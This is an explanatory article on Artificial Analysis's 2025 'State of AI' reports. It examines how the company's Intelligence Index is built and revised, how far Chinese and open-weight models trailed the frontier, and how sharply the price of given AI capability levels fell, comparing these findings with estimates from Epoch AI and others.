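# The Artificial Analysis "State of AI" reports of 2025: the capability frontier, China, open-weight models and prices

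## The reports and the index behind them

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and sells analysis of the results, publishes a series of slide decks called "State of AI". Six of them cover 2025. They include image, video and speech models and chips, but much of their content tracks language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The decks report which language models are most capable, how far Chinese and freely downloadable models trail the leaders, and how fast the price of a given level of capability falls. All of these findings depend on the company's Intelligence Index, which averages a model's scores on several benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way to mark the answers. The six decks use four different versions of the index, and scores from different versions are hardly comparable.

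### The company

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron began Artificial Analysis as a side project. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), Hill-Smith recalls building a legal research assistant in 2023 and needing to know which model was good enough for each step. He says he found nobody who independently measured quality alongside speed and cost. Their site went live in January 2024, and the first rounds of testing cost them hundreds of dollars. Two years after the launch, they had just over 20 staff.

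The company earns money by selling subscriptions to its reports and data, from $3,000 a quarter, and by running private benchmarks for companies that build AI products. The public gets shortened "highlights editions" of the reports, which omit material including most of the detailed coverage of new releases. Because AI developers are customers as well as subjects, there is a concern about independence. The founders say that no one pays to appear on the public site. They also have what they call a mystery shopper policy. Labs sometimes give the company private access to a model for testing, and could in principle provide a better model there than the one they sell. The company therefore repeats the tests through accounts that don't use its own domain name, so that the lab cannot recognise the tester. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that no lab has objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors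 cannot cheat either.

These measures address paid placement and swapped models, but Artificial Analysis still has commercial and ownership ties to the industry. DeepLearning.AI's article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* discloses that Andrew Ng, the outlet's founder, has invested in Artificial Analysis.

### The six editions

Artificial Analysis issued general editions for the first three quarters of 2025, a year-end edition, and separate decks on China for the first and second quarters. Most carry no publication date, so some of the dates below are only bounds inferred from the contents.

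| Edition | Published | Index version | Latest data inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Q1 | Early 2025, not before 31 January | 1 (four benchmarks) | Market values of 31 January 2025 |
| Q1 | Not before 6 May 2025 | 2 (seven) | April models; image ratings of 6 May |
| China Q2 | May 2025, by the company's own list | 2 (seven) | DeepSeek's R1 update of 28 May |
| Q2 | July 2025 or later | 2 (seven) | July models |
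| Q3 | By 2 November 2025 | 3.0 (ten) | October product launches |
| Year-end | January 2026 or later | 4.0 (ten) | Charts into January 2026 |

Artificial Analysis' *Insights*, the page that lists the reports, dates the second China deck to May. Every slide of the deck is marked "preliminary draft". The deck includes a model from 28 May, so either it came out in the last days of that month or the May date describes the data. The Q3 edition came out no later than 2 November, because a reader had summarised it by then in *My Notes on State of AI Report from Artificial Analysis* (enkrateialucca, 2025).

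Each report is best read as describing the field on the day Artificial Analysis finished it, because the period in its title is only a loose guide to what it covers. The Q1 edition ranks OpenAI's o4-mini first, and the Q2 edition ranks Grok 4 first, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both models came out after the quarter ended, o4-mini in April and Grok 4 in July. The year-end edition is meant to cover releases "up to the end of 2025", but its main chart runs to January 2026 and its founders' letter refers to "early 2026".

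The year-end edition is the latest known. It advertises further quarterly reports to subscribers, including the China report, so editions for 2026 may well exist.

### Some terms

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often part of a word, and developers charge by the token. A reasoning model writes out intermediate text before it answers, which raises its scores but also the cost of each answer. The Q1 edition illustrates the difference with a trick version of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host offers a change of door without first opening one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, gave the answer to the famous version and got it wrong, in about 185 tokens and four seconds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for the change and got it right, in about 1,967 tokens and 21 seconds.

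An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. A proprietary, or closed, model is available only through its developer's products or licensed services. The frontier is the highest index score that any released model has reached by a given date.

### How a score comes about

The company runs the benchmarks itself because developers' figures are not comparable. Hill-Smith told Latent Space, for example, that Google gave its Gemini 1.0 Ultra model 32 worked examples in every topic to beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

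The late 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses uniform prompts and marking, but some settings follow each developer's advice. Every model gets the same plain instructions and no worked examples. Temperature, which controls randomness in the output, is 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. Non-reasoning models may write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while reasoning models may write up to the maximum their developers allow.

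Marking depends on the test. A short program can pick the chosen letter out of a multiple-choice answer, and automated tests can check computer code. For free-form answers a second language model judges whether the response matches the reference answer. Most benchmarks count only first attempts, a rule known as pass@1. If p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and k is the number of attempts over all questions and repeats, then

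pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k.

IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, has 294 questions, and the company asks each five times, so k is 1,470.

Repeats matter because a model at a temperature above zero can answer the same question differently on each run. Hill-Smith calls the variation on a single run of a small multiple-choice test "pretty enormous". The company chooses the number of repeats to keep the whole index accurate to within about one point at 95% confidence. If two models' scores have independent errors of that size, the error on the difference between them is about 1.4 points (the square root of two), so a one-point lead is within the margin of error.

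That margin covers random variation between runs, but not the choice of questions or grader. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its benchmarks and updated the tasks and grader of a fourth. Most index scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model.

The last step in calculating the index is a weighted average. In version 5.0.1, of November 2026, four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) count for 25% each, and individual benchmarks count for between 5% and 15%. AA-Briefcase, a simulation of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, which is used in chess and based on comparing competitors in pairs, rather than a percentage of correct answers. The company subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500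 becomes 0.5, which adds 7.5 points to the index at a weight of 15%.

### Four versions, and one model with two scores

The China Q1 edition averages scores on four benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond (science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming exercises). Version 2 of the index, from 11 February 2025, had seven. It kept GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, replaced MMLU with the harder MMLU-Pro, and added Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions across many fields), the mathematics contest AIME and two coding tests. Version 3, from September, had ten, including two new tests of agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. Version 4, from January 2026, also had ten, three of them new: a test of office tasks, a test of research-level physics, and a knowledge test that penalises invented answers. Version 5.0.1 has nine.

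Artificial Analysis removes tests from the index mainly because they saturate, meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to tell them apart. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4 dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench for this reason. Artificial Analysis gave the same reason in June 2026 for removing IFBench and in September 2026 for removing GPQA Diamond. Version 5.0.1 contains none of version 2's seven benchmarks in their original form.

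In September, Artificial Analysis also announced that it had doubled the share of the index that rests on private test material, to 40%, to give labs less chance to game the tests. Hill-Smith had told Latent Space that even a lab that never trains on the test questions will work on whatever everyone measures, so scores can rise faster than general ability. The founders see new tests as the only remedy, but each new test means that new index scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

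DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, is an example of a break in the index. It scores 89 in the China Q1 edition and 60 in the China Q2 edition. (That edition also lists an "R1" at 68, but this is the May update, a different model with the same name.) Grok 4 scores 73 in the Q2 edition and 65 in the Q3 edition. Both scores fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced easy tests with hard ones, not because the models got worse. Between Grok 4's two scores, two tests left the index and five were added, bringing the total from seven to ten. If all tests counted equally and Grok 4 had scored 95 on each of the two that left, its seven old scores would sum to 511 and its ten new ones to 650. An average of about 66 on the five added tests would then lower its score by eight points without any change in its abilities.

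Differences between models' scores also change from one version of the index to the next. The first China deck puts R1 ten points above DeepSeek's earlier V3 (89 against 79), while the second puts it fourteen points above (60 against 46). This affects the score gap, a measure the reports rely on, which is the distance in index points between two groups' best models on the same date. A five-point gap in one edition may not be equivalent to a five-point gap in the next. The time lag, which is the time between the two groups' first models to reach a given score, is less affected, because a new version that keeps the models' ranking also keeps the order in which they reached a given level. The lag can still change when the new tests favour one group.

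Within a single edition, the charts label all scores with one version of the index, so a curve over time is drawn on one scale. But Humanity's Last Exam, which is part of the index, selected its questions by trying them on GPT-4o, o1 and a few other models of 2024, and Artificial Analysis warns that the exam may be biased against those models. A curve that runs from them to the models of 2025 will look somewhat steeper than it should.

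### Scores that nobody measured

Some scores on these charts are estimates. When Artificial Analysis had not yet tested a model, it estimated the score from the developer's claims and comparable results, and marked it with a footnote or an asterisk. In the China Q1 edition, the estimates cover 12 of the 18 Chinese models in the main ranking and several older models, such as Alibaba's first Qwen chat models and Meta's Llama 65B. The top American score, 94 for OpenAI's o3, is also an estimate, scaled up from the measured score of its predecessor, o1. The five-point American lead in that chart is the gap between this estimate and R1's measured score of 89. OpenAI's o1, at 90, led R1 by one point.

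The second China deck's scores for the top Chinese models are more reliable. Seven of the 12 Chinese models in its main comparison still have estimated scores, but the two best, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, do not. The estimates mostly affect claims about how many other Chinese labs are close behind.

### The Progress Index

By November 2026 Artificial Analysis had changed how it charts progress over time. An earlier Japanese copy of its trends page, *AIトレンド*, plotted version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, which dates from September. The current page, *AI Trends*, still uses the Intelligence Index for today's rankings but uses a new Progress Index for charts over time, including those that compare countries and those that compare open-weight with proprietary models. The page describes the Progress Index in one line, as an "item response theory estimate of general capability" across the company's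 evaluations.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it serves to compare students who sat different exams. The research group Epoch AI builds its own capabilities index this way, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* and the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), explain the approach. Each model has an unknown ability C and each benchmark an unknown difficulty D, both on one scale. A third number, a, sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The expected score is

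1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all known scores at once.

For example, if a is 1 and an old test has a difficulty of 0, Model A's score of 80% on that test gives it an ability of 1.39. Model M scores 90% on the old test, which gives it an ability of 2.20, and 50% on a new test, which means the new test's difficulty is also 2.20. Model B takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its ability is 2.20. B is therefore stronger than A, although its raw score is 30 points lower. A plain average would rank A higher because it ignores the difference in difficulty between the tests.

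For that reason, the blogger datamager used this method to rebuild the company's data in *The AI progress number that always*. The resulting frontier climbs from early 2023 to mid-2026 without a reset.

The repair needs reliable links between the old and new tests. In the example, B's estimated ability depends entirely on M. If few models took both sets of tests, an error in one model's results shifts the estimates for a whole era of models. Saturated tests make poor links because small score differences near the top of the scale have a large effect. A rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to estimated ability, compared with 0.04 for a rise from 50% to 51%, so a little luck can look like progress. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* also points out that a model's score in Epoch's index changes when other models are added to the data, and the same would probably happen in any index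 that fits all models together.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that benchmark scores reflect more than one kind of ability, and fits four axes instead of one. Artificial Analysis's own tests moved from exam questions towards long office and coding tasks between 2025 and late 2026. If those require different abilities, a single curve through both partly reflects the change in tests. The Progress Index came too late for the 2025 reports, whose charts all use the version of the Intelligence Index that was current at the time.

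## The frontier, and how far China and open-weight models trailed

An American lab ranked first in all six decks on 2025. OpenAI led in every deck except the Q2 edition, where xAI led with Grok 4. In the table, a word in brackets such as "high" is the reasoning effort at which Artificial Analysis ran the model.

| Edition | Index version | Leader | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 2 | o4-mini (high), 70 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68 |
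| Q2 | 2 | Grok 4, 73 | o3-pro, 71; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70; DeepSeek R1 (May update), 68 |
| Q3 | 3.0 | GPT-5 (high), 68 | Grok 4, 65; Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 63; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60 |
| Year-end | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 (xhigh), 51 | Claude Opus 4.5, 49; Gemini 3 Pro, 48 |

The Q1 and year-end highlights name a leader but give no score. The Q1 figures above come from the second China deck, which uses the same index version. The year-end figures come from DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

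GPT-5's three-point lead in Q3 is clearly larger than the margin of error, which is about 1.4 points for a difference between two models. The two-point leads in the other editions probably are too, but the scores are printed as whole numbers, so a lead of two could be anything from one to three. Claude Opus 4.5's one-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is too small to settle second place. The year-end deck lists the top three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one slide, but as OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic on another. The scores support the first list.

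The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks by item response theory, also ranked GPT-5 first in Q3, at 150 against 147.4 for Grok 4. Its leader at the end of the year is less clear. In December 2025, Epoch AI had Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0 (uncertainty range 149 to 157). By May 2026, it had revised the scores to 153.5 and 153.7, which reversed the order. Both indices had an American model in first place, but which one depended on the choice of tests.

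### Score gap and time lag

The score gap, in index points, and the time lag, in months, are linked by the leaders' pace:

time lag ≈ score gap / points the leaders gain per month.

If the leaders speed up, the score gap can therefore grow while the time lag shrinks. This happened between the United States and China on Epoch AI's scores. In May 2024 a Chinese model passed GPT-4 for the first time, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The score gap was then about four points (126 for GPT-4, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later). By December 2025 the lag was down to eight months, because Chinese labs had yet to pass OpenAI's o3, released in April. But the score gap had more than doubled, to almost nine points (154 for Gemini 3 Pro, 145 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max).

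The lag also depends on when one measures it. It is shortest when the trailing group releases a better model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. If a lab matches a rival's model after three months and then releases nothing better for six, its lag is three months at release, nine months at the end, and six on average. Epoch averages the lag over all days. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's scores to measure the lag at release, which gives lower numbers for the same models.

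### "Less than three months"

The second China deck's headline finding is that the American lead shrank "from more than a year to less than three months". Artificial Analysis doesn't name the two models behind the second figure, but only a few pairs on the chart fit. DeepSeek's R1 update of 28 May 2025 scored 68, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google first released nine weeks earlier, on 25 March. The deck names o3 as the overall leader, and OpenAI released it on 16 April, six weeks before the R1 update. Both intervals are under three months, although R1 was still two points short of OpenAI's best score. The "more than a year" fits the GPT-4 era, and Epoch's independent figure of 14 months for that era supports it.

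Epoch's scores suggest a longer lag for the R1 update. The update scored 141.8, which is closer to the 141.0 of OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January, than to the 144.0 of the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If o3-mini is the right match, China was about four months behind. The uncertainty ranges for R1 and Gemini overlap, so a two-month lag is still possible.

A bigger problem is that release dates show when the public got a model, not when the lab had it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it almost four months later. In its first China deck, Artificial Analysis charted o3 as the American leader, with an estimated score, before its release. The R1 update came more than five months after the o3 announcement, and OpenAI must have had o3 for some time before announcing it. Chinese labs also hold models back for testing. The public lag understates the real one if American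 labs hold models back for longer, and overstates it if Chinese labs do. None of the decks has data on how long labs hold models back.

The finding also reflected a very good week for DeepSeek. "Less than three months" fairly describes China's lag on this index in late May 2025, but the gap was at a low point then, and the figure is a poor guide to the year as a whole. Grok 4 came out six weeks later and raised the American lead on the index from two points to five. By December, on Epoch's scores, China's best model was still behind a model from April.

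### Open-weight and proprietary models

The Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are different measures, though people often treat them as the same. They are similar in size because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the American frontier is closed. But ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent kept their best models proprietary in 2025, and Meta, Nvidia and later OpenAI released open weights. An open release by an American lab can narrow the open-weight gap without reducing China's lag.

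The gap between open-weight models and the frontier narrowed and widened with individual releases. In the Q1 edition, Artificial Analysis credited the January version of R1 with closing most of the gap that OpenAI's o1 had opened in late 2024, and noted that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had since widened it. In the Q2 edition, it reported that the R1 update had narrowed the gap and Grok 4 had widened it.

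Both editions use version 2 of the index, so their scores can be compared over time. At the end of April 2025 the best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B at 62, eight points behind o4-mini. The R1 update cut the gap to two points in May, and Grok 4 widened it to five in July. Epoch's scores, which draw on a broader set of tests, give gaps of about 7.4, 5.0 and 5.7 points for the same dates. They also show the gap narrowing and then widening, but R1's catch-up looks much smaller.

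Much of this gap came from reasoning models. Among models that don't reason before answering, open-weight models led in the Q1 edition, with DeepSeek's V3 first and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick second. By the Q2 edition, the proprietary Claude 4 Opus narrowly led the open-weight Kimi K2, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI.

Artificial Analysis concluded that the gap "remains steady" for the year, although it wrote on another slide in the same deck that open-weight models were narrowing it. When version 4.0 launched, GPT-5.2 scored 51 and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored 42. This nine-point gap can't be compared with the five-point gap in July because the tests had changed. "Steady" seems a reasonable summary of a gap that varied this much, but the highlights edition doesn't include a series of scores to check it against.

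### The country lead among open-weight models

China took the lead in open weights in November 2024, when Alibaba's QwQ 32B Preview overtook Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Unlike Llama, QwQ was a reasoning model, which helps explain how it could win with 32 billion parameters against 405 billion. DeepSeek's R1 extended the lead in January 2025. In the Q2 edition, Artificial Analysis named four labs behind the leading open-weight models, all Chinese: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot.

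This lead reflects release policy as much as ability. Chinese labs often publish the weights of their flagship models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't. The main American exception was Meta, which released no new model between April 2025 and the year-end edition.

OpenAI then published gpt-oss-120B on 5 August, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In the Q3 edition, Artificial Analysis ranked it as the leading open-weight model, but Epoch scored it at 139.6, behind both the R1 update (141.8) and a version of Qwen3 that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier (145.3). On Epoch's measure, the United States never regained the open-weight lead. One possible reason for the difference between the rankings is that version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, introduced in September, gave weight to tool use and instruction-following, where gpt-oss may have been relatively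 strong. The Q3 highlights don't break the scores down far enough to tell.

Any lead that American open-weight models held was short. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November, and the year-end chart shows it as the next step up after gpt-oss-120B. GLM-4.7 followed in December. The year-end edition describes the best open-weight models as increasingly Chinese.

### Images and video

China's position was stronger in images and video. Artificial Analysis ranks these models by Elo ratings, which it computes from users' votes between pairs of outputs. In the second China deck, OpenAI's GPT-4o led ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 in image generation by four Elo points, about a 50.6% preference, which Artificial Analysis called parity. In text-to-video, Google's Veo 3 led Kling 2.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, by 134 points, or about a 68% preference. ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 then took first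 place in both text-to-video and image-to-video in the Q2 edition. In Q3, Kling 2.5 Turbo was first in both, while Seedream 4.0 led text-to-image and Google led image editing. By the end of the year, the American company Runway had the top video model, and Artificial Analysis described the US and China as level in images and video.

### What other estimates find

Estimates of the lag from outside Artificial Analysis range from three to ten months. Several come from Epoch AI. Its index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, while the versions of the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis used for most of 2025 drew on seven to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds results for particular skills. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones, whose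 questions are not available to developers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | China and the US, late May 2025 | Under 3 months |
| Epoch AI | China and the US, daily average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
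| Epoch AI | Open and closed, earlier estimate | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 at release, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Semafor, on the UK institute | Open and closed, cyber skills, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
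| Epoch AI | Open and closed, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

Some of these numbers differ because they measure different things. Epoch's seven months for China is an average that includes the long lags of 2023 and 2024, whereas "less than three months" describes the lag in the days after a release. Those long early lags probably also explain why Epoch's figure for China is higher than its figures for open weights, even though the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Until late 2024 the leading open-weight model was often American, so open-weight models trailed the frontier by less than Chinese models did.

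The difference between public and private tests is more worrying for the reports. Developers can train on public questions, or on material that resembles them. If the makers of open-weight models do this more than their closed rivals, public benchmarks will make those models look closer to the frontier than they are. The 2025 Intelligence Index consisted mostly of public tests, so it may understate the gaps. The difference could also arise because the private tests happen to cover skills at which open-weight models are weaker. Open-weight models lag further behind in cyber skills and visual reasoning, so the choice of skills to test matters a good deal.

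The measured lag also depends on the index used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* calls the Artificial Analysis index a "rather crude" way to measure the lag and repeats the measurement with Epoch's scores. A chart based on the Artificial Analysis index shows the lag collapsing in the most recent months, but the version based on Epoch's scores does not. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the open-weight gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

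Together, the estimates make it plausible that open-weight models have generally trailed the frontier by three to six months since early 2025, and by longer on private tests and some specialised skills. China's lag has been similar or somewhat longer. The reports' figures are at the low end of this range.

### Standings in 2026

In June 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 of the index. yaroslavvb points out that this matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the leading proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

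A month later Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model announced on 16 July, came third on the index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model to date. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

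American labs pulled ahead again in September. Artificial Analysis' *Articles* page records Claude Opus 5.5 taking first place on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reaching second within a week. Gemini 4 Argon returned Google to the top three labs on 30 September. These rankings used version 4 of the index, which Artificial Analysis replaced in October. The highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China in early October was France's Mistral Large 4.

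## How far prices fell, and for what

The price findings in the 2025 reports range from a halving within one quarter to a fall of more than a thousandfold in about two years. The range is this wide because there are several prices to track, and they moved at very different speeds:

- The list price per token is what a provider charges for a given model.
- The price at a capability threshold is the lowest list price among all models that reach a fixed index score.
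- The price of the best model is what the frontier costs on a given date.
- The cost per task counts all the tokens that a model uses to finish a piece of work.

The reports' largest numbers all concern the price at a capability threshold.

### The blended price

Providers charge separately for input and output tokens, and output usually costs several times more. Artificial Analysis combined the two into a blended price, which assumes three input tokens for every output token:

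blended price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4.

Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025) lists DeepInfra as the cheapest provider of the May R1 update, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.15 per million output tokens. At a 3:1 ratio of input to output tokens, the blended price is about $0.91 per million tokens.

A ratio of three input tokens to one output token suits a user who pastes in a long document and wants a short answer, but it suits reasoning models poorly. In 2025 a full run of the index involved about 5 million input tokens, and the R1 update used 99 million tokens, nearly all of them output. At DeepInfra's prices, that mix averages about $2.07 per million tokens, more than twice the blended price.

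### What each edition found

The figures in the table below come from Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* reports for Q1, Q2 and Q3 2025 and the year-end edition. The last column converts each price drop to a yearly rate, as if the pace had held for twelve months.

| Edition | Threshold | Period | Fall in blended price | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Above 50, version 2 | September 2024 to spring 2025 | About 32-fold | About 180-fold |
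| Q1 | Level of the original GPT-4 | March 2023 to spring 2025 | Over 1,000-fold | About 25-fold or more |
| Q2 | 50 or above, version 2 | April to June 2025 | $0.26 to $0.063, about 4-fold | About 290-fold |
| Q3 | 40 or above, version 3 | July to September 2025 | About half or more | 16-fold or more |
| Year-end | Level of OpenAI's o1, version 4.0 | 2025 | 128-fold | 128-fold |

The yearly rates calculated from single quarters are unreliable, because a single cheap release can move the price at a threshold. Each threshold's price history also begins with the first model to reach it, which is usually one of the most expensive of its day, so the price tends to fall fastest soon afterwards. This is probably why the price of the o1 level, which was new at the start of 2025, fell so much faster than the price of the GPT-4 level did over two years.

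Customers also had to switch models to benefit from falling prices. For *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected Artificial Analysis's past prices from the Internet Archive and found only one case of a developer changing the price of an existing proprietary model. The price of reaching a given capability threshold fell because new, cheaper models reached it.

The best models became cheaper much more slowly than GPT-4-level capability, whose price had fallen more than a thousandfold in two years. Artificial Analysis noted "smaller price changes at the highest intelligence levels" in the Q3 edition and described price reductions at the frontier as "gradual and stepwise" in the year-end edition. GPT-4 had a blended price of $37.50 per million tokens at its launch in March 2023. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50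 per million output tokens, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Its blended price is $20, so OpenAI's flagship became about half as expensive per token in three and a half years.

### A thousandfold or a hundredfold

All four general editions contain a graphic that describes GPT-4-level capability as "100x cheaper" than the original GPT-4. In the Q1 edition, it comes five slides after the claim of a more than thousandfold price drop. From a starting price of $37.50 per million tokens, a hundredfold drop would give a price of about 38 cents, and a drop of more than a thousandfold would give a price below 4 cents.

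In Epoch AI's dataset, the cheapest models that matched GPT-4 by March 2025 cost between $0.07 and $0.18, depending on the benchmark, a fall of roughly 210- to 540-fold. The Q1 edition's thousandfold figure is still plausible because its price chart includes very small new models such as Google's Gemma 3 4B. The hundredfold figure was already too low by March 2025. Artificial Analysis kept repeating it into January 2026, although it had found prices falling in every intelligence band in the second quarter alone.

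The "100x" may be a rounded estimate of how much less computing a GPT-4-level answer requires, rather than a fall in market price, since the same graphic lists three sources of efficiency that multiply to about 90. The remaining tenfold fall in price would then need another explanation, such as lower profit margins. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the difference.

### The cheapest model at a threshold

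In the Q2 edition, Artificial Analysis called a score of 50 "frontier-level", but the best model in that edition, Grok 4, scored 73. Models much nearer the top cost far more than $0.063. The R1 update, which scored 68, had a blended price of $0.91 at its cheapest provider, over 14 times as much.

The $0.063 price was probably for a small model that DeepSeek released alongside the R1 update. DeepSeek made it by distillation, which means training a small model on text from a larger one, in this case R1's written-out reasoning. The small model had 8 billion parameters, against R1's 671 billion, and scored 52. Artificial Analysis noted at the time that this was only one point higher than Alibaba's model of the same size, a difference unlikely to be noticeable in real use.

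Later tests show how narrow the model's abilities were. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B*, which republishes Artificial Analysis's data from April 2026, gives the model 93.2% on the mathematics problems of MATH-500 but 1.5% on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. The model's estimated score on the index had dropped to 16 because the index by then contained many more agent tasks. The price fall of spring 2025 therefore benefited people with mathematics problems to solve but meant little to anyone building an agent.

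Small models also tend to be less accurate on factual questions. In the year-end edition, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy on these questions rose reliably with parameter count among open-weight models. A small model and a large one with the same index score are therefore not interchangeable, and the price at a threshold is best read as the lowest price of any model that reaches that score on a particular set of tests.

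### Why bills can rise while prices fall

The graphic with the "100x" claim also tries to explain why demand for computing kept growing. On one side are three factors that reduce the cost of a query: smaller models (about 1/10 of the computing), better software (1/3) and newer chips (1/3). On the other side are three that raise it: larger models for harder work (5 times the computing), reasoning (10 times the tokens) and agents (20 times the requests). Multiplying them gives

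efficiency: 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/90
demand: 5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000
net: 1,000 / 90 ≈ 11.

A heavy query in 2025 would therefore cost about 11 times as much as a query to the original GPT-4. This is consistent with the graphic's other claim, that a "deep research" query, in which an agent runs many searches and writes a report, can cost more than ten times as much as an original GPT-4 query.

Artificial Analysis calls these figures "highly indicative", and the result is sensitive to them. Without agents, the net factor is 50/90, so a large reasoning model would answer a single question for about half of what GPT-4 cost. The cost rises only because agents make many requests, and the number of requests varies greatly between tasks. If an agent makes 5 requests instead of 20, the factor falls from 11 to less than 3.

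The graphic's factor of 10 for reasoning is somewhat high as an average, based on the reports' own measurements. In the Q2 edition, reasoning models used an average of about 78 million output tokens to complete the index, compared with about 10 million for other models, a ratio of nearly 8. In the Q3 edition, the averages were 77 million and 14 million, a ratio of 5.5, although the index had changed in between. Token use can also rise between versions of the same model, as with the R1 update, which used 40% more tokens than the January version.

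The top of the range is much higher than 11 times. Artificial Analysis reported in its Q2 edition that deep research queries cost up to $28 each in testing. At GPT-4's original blended price, a query of 1,000 tokens cost about 4 cents, so the most expensive research query cost as much as about 750 of those queries, though it also did much more work.

### What other price studies find

Like the reports, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model at or above a fixed score, but it did so separately for six benchmarks. It fitted a trend line to each series of cheapest models and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest trends all began after January 2024, and the median was 200-fold when Epoch used only data from after that date. Epoch used the 3:1 blend and took most of its prices from Artificial Analysis. It left out reasoning models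 because their heavy token use makes comparisons of price per token misleading. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the study period as April 2023 to March 2025.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, more than 280-fold, in "approximately 18 months". This figure is widely repeated, but the dates given, November 2022 and October 2024, are almost two years apart. Prices therefore fell about 20-fold per year, not the 43-fold that 18 months would imply. Both prices also match Epoch's dataset, so the figure is hardly independent evidence.

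Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a whole test, rather than the price per token, by multiplying Artificial Analysis's token prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch's benchmark runs. Among models with the best combinations of score and cost, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and about 12-fold on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). They summarise the trend as 5- to 10-fold a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the estimate was also about 5-fold, but with only 13 data points the interval was wide enough to include no fall.

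They say their rates are lower than Epoch's because they count tokens, start in April 2024 and so miss the early price falls, and include many more models. In their data, too, the rate depends heavily on the score level. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

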